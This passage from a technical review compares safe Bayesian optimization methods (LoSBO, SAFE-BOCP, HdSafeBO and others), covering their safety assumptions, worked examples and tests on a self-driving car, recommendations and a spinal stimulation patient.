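Suppose the true score at x = 0 is 1, L = 1, h = 0 and no measurement error exceeds 0.1. With E = 0.1, one trial there certifies options within a distance of 0.8 to 1, depending on the error. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that a user may prefer to double E, because otherwise the search may try an option that scores just above h, get a measurement below h, and trigger an emergency stop although nothing unsafe happened. Doubling E to 0.2 reduces the distance to between 0.7 and 0.9.

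The margin is now E + L·d(x, x′). The distance from the trial replaces σ(x) as the local part, and L replaces β as the global multiplier. Because L must cover the steepest part of the range, one steep stretch forces short steps everywhere.

In the earlier comparison on 100 functions, LoSBO used β = 2 and had no unsafe trial in a million runs. Only 0.018 percent of its runs never started, and its final performance was 90.90 percent, compared with 82.45 percent for SafeOpt with the true norm.

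However, the setup favored LoSBO. The team again set L to 1.1 times the true steepest slope, which a real user does not know. They tested SafeOpt with wrong norms and both algorithms with wrong length-scales, but did not test LoSBO with a wrong L. Every starting option also cleared the threshold by at least E, which is nearly all LoSBO needs to begin.

The noise settings probably widened the gap as well. According to the paper, the GP's modeled noise level was ten times the largest real error, which gave SafeOpt a margin of about 1 at an option it had just measured. A modeled noise level of 0.01 would have cut that margin to about 0.14, compared with 0.02 for LoSBO.

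LoSBO is also not guaranteed to explore everything it could safely reach. SafeOpt's guarantee relies on repeated trials that narrow the expanders' intervals, but LoSBO certifies points only through high enough measurements, so narrowing an interval does not certify any points. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some functions, though they never saw this happen, and they argue that a user can improve poor exploration by adjusting β.

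A companion algorithm does not need a grid of options. Each trial certifies a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around the measured option as safe, so ordinary optimization software can search each ball separately. On one-dimensional functions, the algorithm did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with the true norm. On standard test functions with two to ten inputs, the only comparison was with random search.

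### Is a slope easier to judge than a norm?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that an algorithm's safety should depend only on assumptions that its users can judge. In their view, users cannot judge a norm bound, but control engineers have long worked with limits on slopes and measurement errors.

This argument is good for users who have a simulator or a physical model, but weaker for those who have only trials. In the earlier example of a dip between measurements, the steepest slope between neighboring trials is 5.2. A user who adds 10 percent and sets L = 5.7 would certify x = 0.55 with a lower bound of 0.71, although the true score there is −0.22. The true steepest slope for the dip of width 0.04 is about 85, and with L = 85 a user could certify only options within 0.012 of a trial that scored 1. Fiedler and colleagues themselves rule out estimating L from trials during the run, because those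 trials would already have to be safe.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers choose L in practice. The paper extends LoSBO to several safety requirements and uses it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra, the first real-world test of this type of algorithm. Each trial was one lap of a test track. The car had to stay within 2 meters of its planned path, and it had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after the software fed the controller a false 1-meter position error on a straight.

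For the simulations, the team estimated L from a grid of points and their knowledge of the system. For the car, they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned in simulation. They used L = 4 for the path requirement when tuning one controller setting, scaled from 0 to 1. If a lap's largest path error is 1 meter, there is 1 meter to spare. With the simulations' error limit of 0.1, the path requirement then allows settings up to (1 − 0.1)/4 = 0.225 away, about a fifth of the range.

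Neither experiment violated a requirement. The first improved performance by 70 percent in 15 laps. The second started from a better controller, tuned all three settings and gained another 28 percent in 13 laps.

Twenty-eight safe laps are weak evidence that L was right, since they would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10 percent per lap. Estimates of the slope also varied. For the turning requirement, the team used L = 3 in the simulations and 1.5 on the car. During the car tests, communication faults fed some false measurements into the search. Menn and colleagues take the good outcome as a sign of robustness, but a false measurement can break the error limit the proof depends on. A measurement that was too high could have led the search to certify an unsafe setting.

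The simulations don't show a safety advantage either, since neither the new algorithm nor SafeOpt-MC violated a requirement in 100 runs of each experiment. The new algorithm's clearest practical gain is that the user can re-estimate the GP's settings during the run. Menn and colleagues point to earlier applications in which re-estimating them with SafeOpt-MC led to violations.

### Dropping the slope limit instead

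Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, instead drop L because they consider it difficult to set, and certify options with the GP-only rule. They take β from the 2017 formula, which needs the norm bound B.

Their contribution is a better way to choose trials. SafeOpt prefers the option with the widest interval, but a wide interval is only an indirect sign that a trial would be useful. If measurements there are very noisy, a trial may reveal little. The new algorithm calculates how much a trial at a safe option x should reveal about whether an uncertified option z is safe. It uses a similar calculation to search for the best score. Neither calculation needs a grid.

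If B is correct, the GP-only rule's safety guarantee holds. Bottero and colleagues also prove that the search eventually certifies the largest region it can safely learn about, and finds the best score there to any chosen accuracy. In 2021, Berkenkamp and colleagues had found such a proof difficult to obtain for the GP-only rule.

Better trials reduce σ(x) faster, but the margin is still βσ(x). When β is so large that the rule certifies no new points, as can happen in the one-trial example, there is no better trial to choose. Norm estimators such as the one in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* could supply B, but the safety guarantee would then depend on their assumptions.

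### Correcting the multiplier after each failure

SAFE-BOCP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, allows some unsafe trials instead of aiming for none. The user chooses α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials in a run of T trials, and the algorithm raises β after an unsafe trial and lowers it after a safe one. This idea comes from online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's error bars according to how often they have been wrong.

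The algorithm keeps a running total Δ. After each trial it sets

Δ ← Δ + η(err − a),

where err is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. The number a is an internal target slightly stricter than α:

a = (Tα − 1 − 1/η + Δ₁/η) / (T − 1),

where Δ₁ is the starting value of Δ. The next β is the number of standard deviations that would cover a share Δ of a normal distribution. A Δ of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. At 0 or below, β is 0 and there is no margin. At 1 or above, β is infinite, so the algorithm can try only its starting options.

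With T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, a is 0.276. Each safe trial lowers Δ by 0.55, and each unsafe trial raises it by 1.45. A run might begin like this:

| Trial | β | Result | Δ after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | safe | −0.55 |
| 2 | 0 | unsafe | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.64 | safe | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.45 | unsafe | 1.80 |
| 5 | infinite | safe (starting option) | 1.24 |
| 6 | infinite | safe (starting option) | 0.69 |
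| 7 | 1.02 | | |

The guarantee follows from how Δ is updated. An unsafe trial raises Δ by 1.45 and can happen only while Δ is below 1, so Δ never exceeds 2.45. Adding up the updates shows that the number of unsafe trials equals the total change in Δ divided by η, plus aT. That is at most 2.45/2 + 0.276 × 50 = 15, or 30 percent of the 50 trials.

The argument needs only safe starting options and noiseless safety results. It does not use the kernel, the length-scale or the norm, and it would hold even if the GP's predictions were useless. The theorem covers every target above 0, but it can't hold in general for targets of less than one unsafe trial per run, because the first β is finite and so the first trial may be unsafe.

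SafeOpt guarantees that there will probably be no unsafe trials if the user's assumptions are right. SAFE-BOCP needs almost no assumptions, but in this example it may make 15 unsafe trials. It also treats a trial that falls just short of the threshold the same as one that destroys the machine. In the example, the search begins with no margin and widens it only after something has gone wrong.

β is still the same for every option. A failure in one part of the range widens the margins everywhere, and a series of safe trials in an easy part narrows them near the dangerous edge.

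When measurements are noisy, an unsafe trial can look safe, so the algorithm counts any result below a stricter threshold as a failure. For 25 trials, a 90 percent guarantee and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1, that threshold is about 0.26 above the real one. Many safe trials then count as failures, which makes the search more cautious. The user also has to know, or estimate from samples, how often large measurement errors occur.

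In simulation, with a length-scale three times too long and a target of at most 30 percent unsafe trials, SAFE-BOCP met the target and found an option worth 97.5 percent of the best score. SafeOpt reached 94.5 percent but exceeded the target for much of the run. With the correct model and a target of 10 percent over 20 trials, SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5 percent, only slightly more than SafeOpt, so being allowed two unsafe trials gained little.

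Zhang and colleagues also tested SAFE-BOCP on film recommendations, counting a rating below 4 as unsafe. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended some films that users disliked. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of such films within each target. The method suits tasks like this one, where a failure does little harm.

A successor, *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026), applies the idea to cases where safe means not much worse than usual practice. Its example is a trial of a new blood pressure drug. Each patient should do about as well as on the standard drug, but nobody observes how a patient on the new drug would have done on the standard one. The algorithm predicts that outcome from earlier data on standard care and adds an allowance, so that the true outcome exceeds the estimate with probability at most ε. It counts a trial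 as unsafe if the patient does worse than this estimate by more than a set tolerance.

Errors in the estimate count toward the total share of failures, so to keep that total at α, the algorithm has to aim for a lower share, (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this target is about 0.04. If the safety rule involves four such estimates, the target drops to about 0.01, or one patient in a hundred.

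In tests with film ratings and a chemical reaction simulator, the share of trials the algorithm counted as unsafe stayed below α, and only a few of these were actually unsafe. When the tolerance was small, the algorithm often fell back on standard care. The theorem states that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α, but it relies on a result by Zhang and colleagues that limits only the share of unsafe trials over a whole run. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the rate of violations is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medical ones.

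### Accepting a chance of harm in every trial

Caution can stop a search entirely when there are many settings to tune, because trials are then so far apart that they say little about one another. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, therefore use the upper end of the interval. In their algorithm, HdSafeBO, an option x passes if

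μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ 0.

The user sets β by choosing p, the lowest acceptable probability that a trial is safe. β is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0.16, where an option can pass even if it has an 84 percent chance of being unsafe under the GP. When p is above 0.5, β is negative and the rule becomes the usual lower-bound check. At p = 0.977, the rule is the same as the GP-only rule with a multiplier of 2.

In the one-trial example with a result of 1, the prediction is above 0 everywhere, so every option passes for any p up to 0.5. This includes x = 3, where the trial gives almost no information and the chance of a safe score is about one half.

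The algorithm limits this optimism by searching only a box around the best safe option found so far. It doubles the width of the box after a run of improvements and halves it after a run of failures, and any unsafe result counts as a failure. Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected sum of shortfalls below the threshold. The theory assumes that the safety function is a random draw from the GP, so an overconfident GP makes both p and the bound unreliable.

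In simulations with 1,000 settings but only 40 dimensions that mattered, 81 percent of HdSafeBO's trials were safe, compared with 77 or 78 percent for five rival methods, and HdSafeBO found better options. SafeOpt could not get beyond its starting points. In another simulation, HdSafeBO tuned 3,575 settings of a policy that moved 55 hand-related muscles to turn a bottle upright. No rival method made progress when it searched all the settings directly.

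The team also tested HdSafeBO on a paraplegic patient with electrodes implanted in the spinal cord. In 504 trials over a month, three stimulation patterns were unsafe. They caused large leg movements but no pain or injury. Control of seven of the eight target muscles improved.

The failure rate of 0.6 percent is far lower than the rule itself would require, probably in large part because of the clinicians. The search began with 132 patterns based on clinical experience, and the team had already restricted the range of options. Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. StageOpt, which relies on lower bounds, did better with its one patient, but the tasks differed, so we can't tell from these two results which approach is safer.

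Other methods, according to Wei and colleagues, give the search a fixed budget of violations to spend, like the safety budget described earlier.

### What each method needs from its user

| Method | Global number | Who can supply it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoSBO and its version for several requirements | Slope limit L and error limit E | An engineer with a simulator or physical model | If too small, unsafe options enter the safe set. If too large, steps become very short or the search never starts. |
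| Information-theoretic safe exploration | Norm bound B, which sets β | Nobody, at present, from ordinary engineering knowledge | If too small, the safety guarantee fails. If too large, the search stays at its starting option. |
| SAFE-BOCP | Target share α of unsafe trials | The user, as a decision about acceptable harm | If too high, the search may do more harm than the user can accept. If too low, it keeps returning to its starting options. |
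| SAFE-BOCP with an estimated baseline | α and the error rate ε of the estimate | The user, with representative data on standard care | If the data are unrepresentative, the share of unsafe trials can exceed α. |
| HdSafeBO | Probability p that a trial is safe | The user, but the GP's settings must also be right | If the GP is too confident, trials are safe less often than p promises. |
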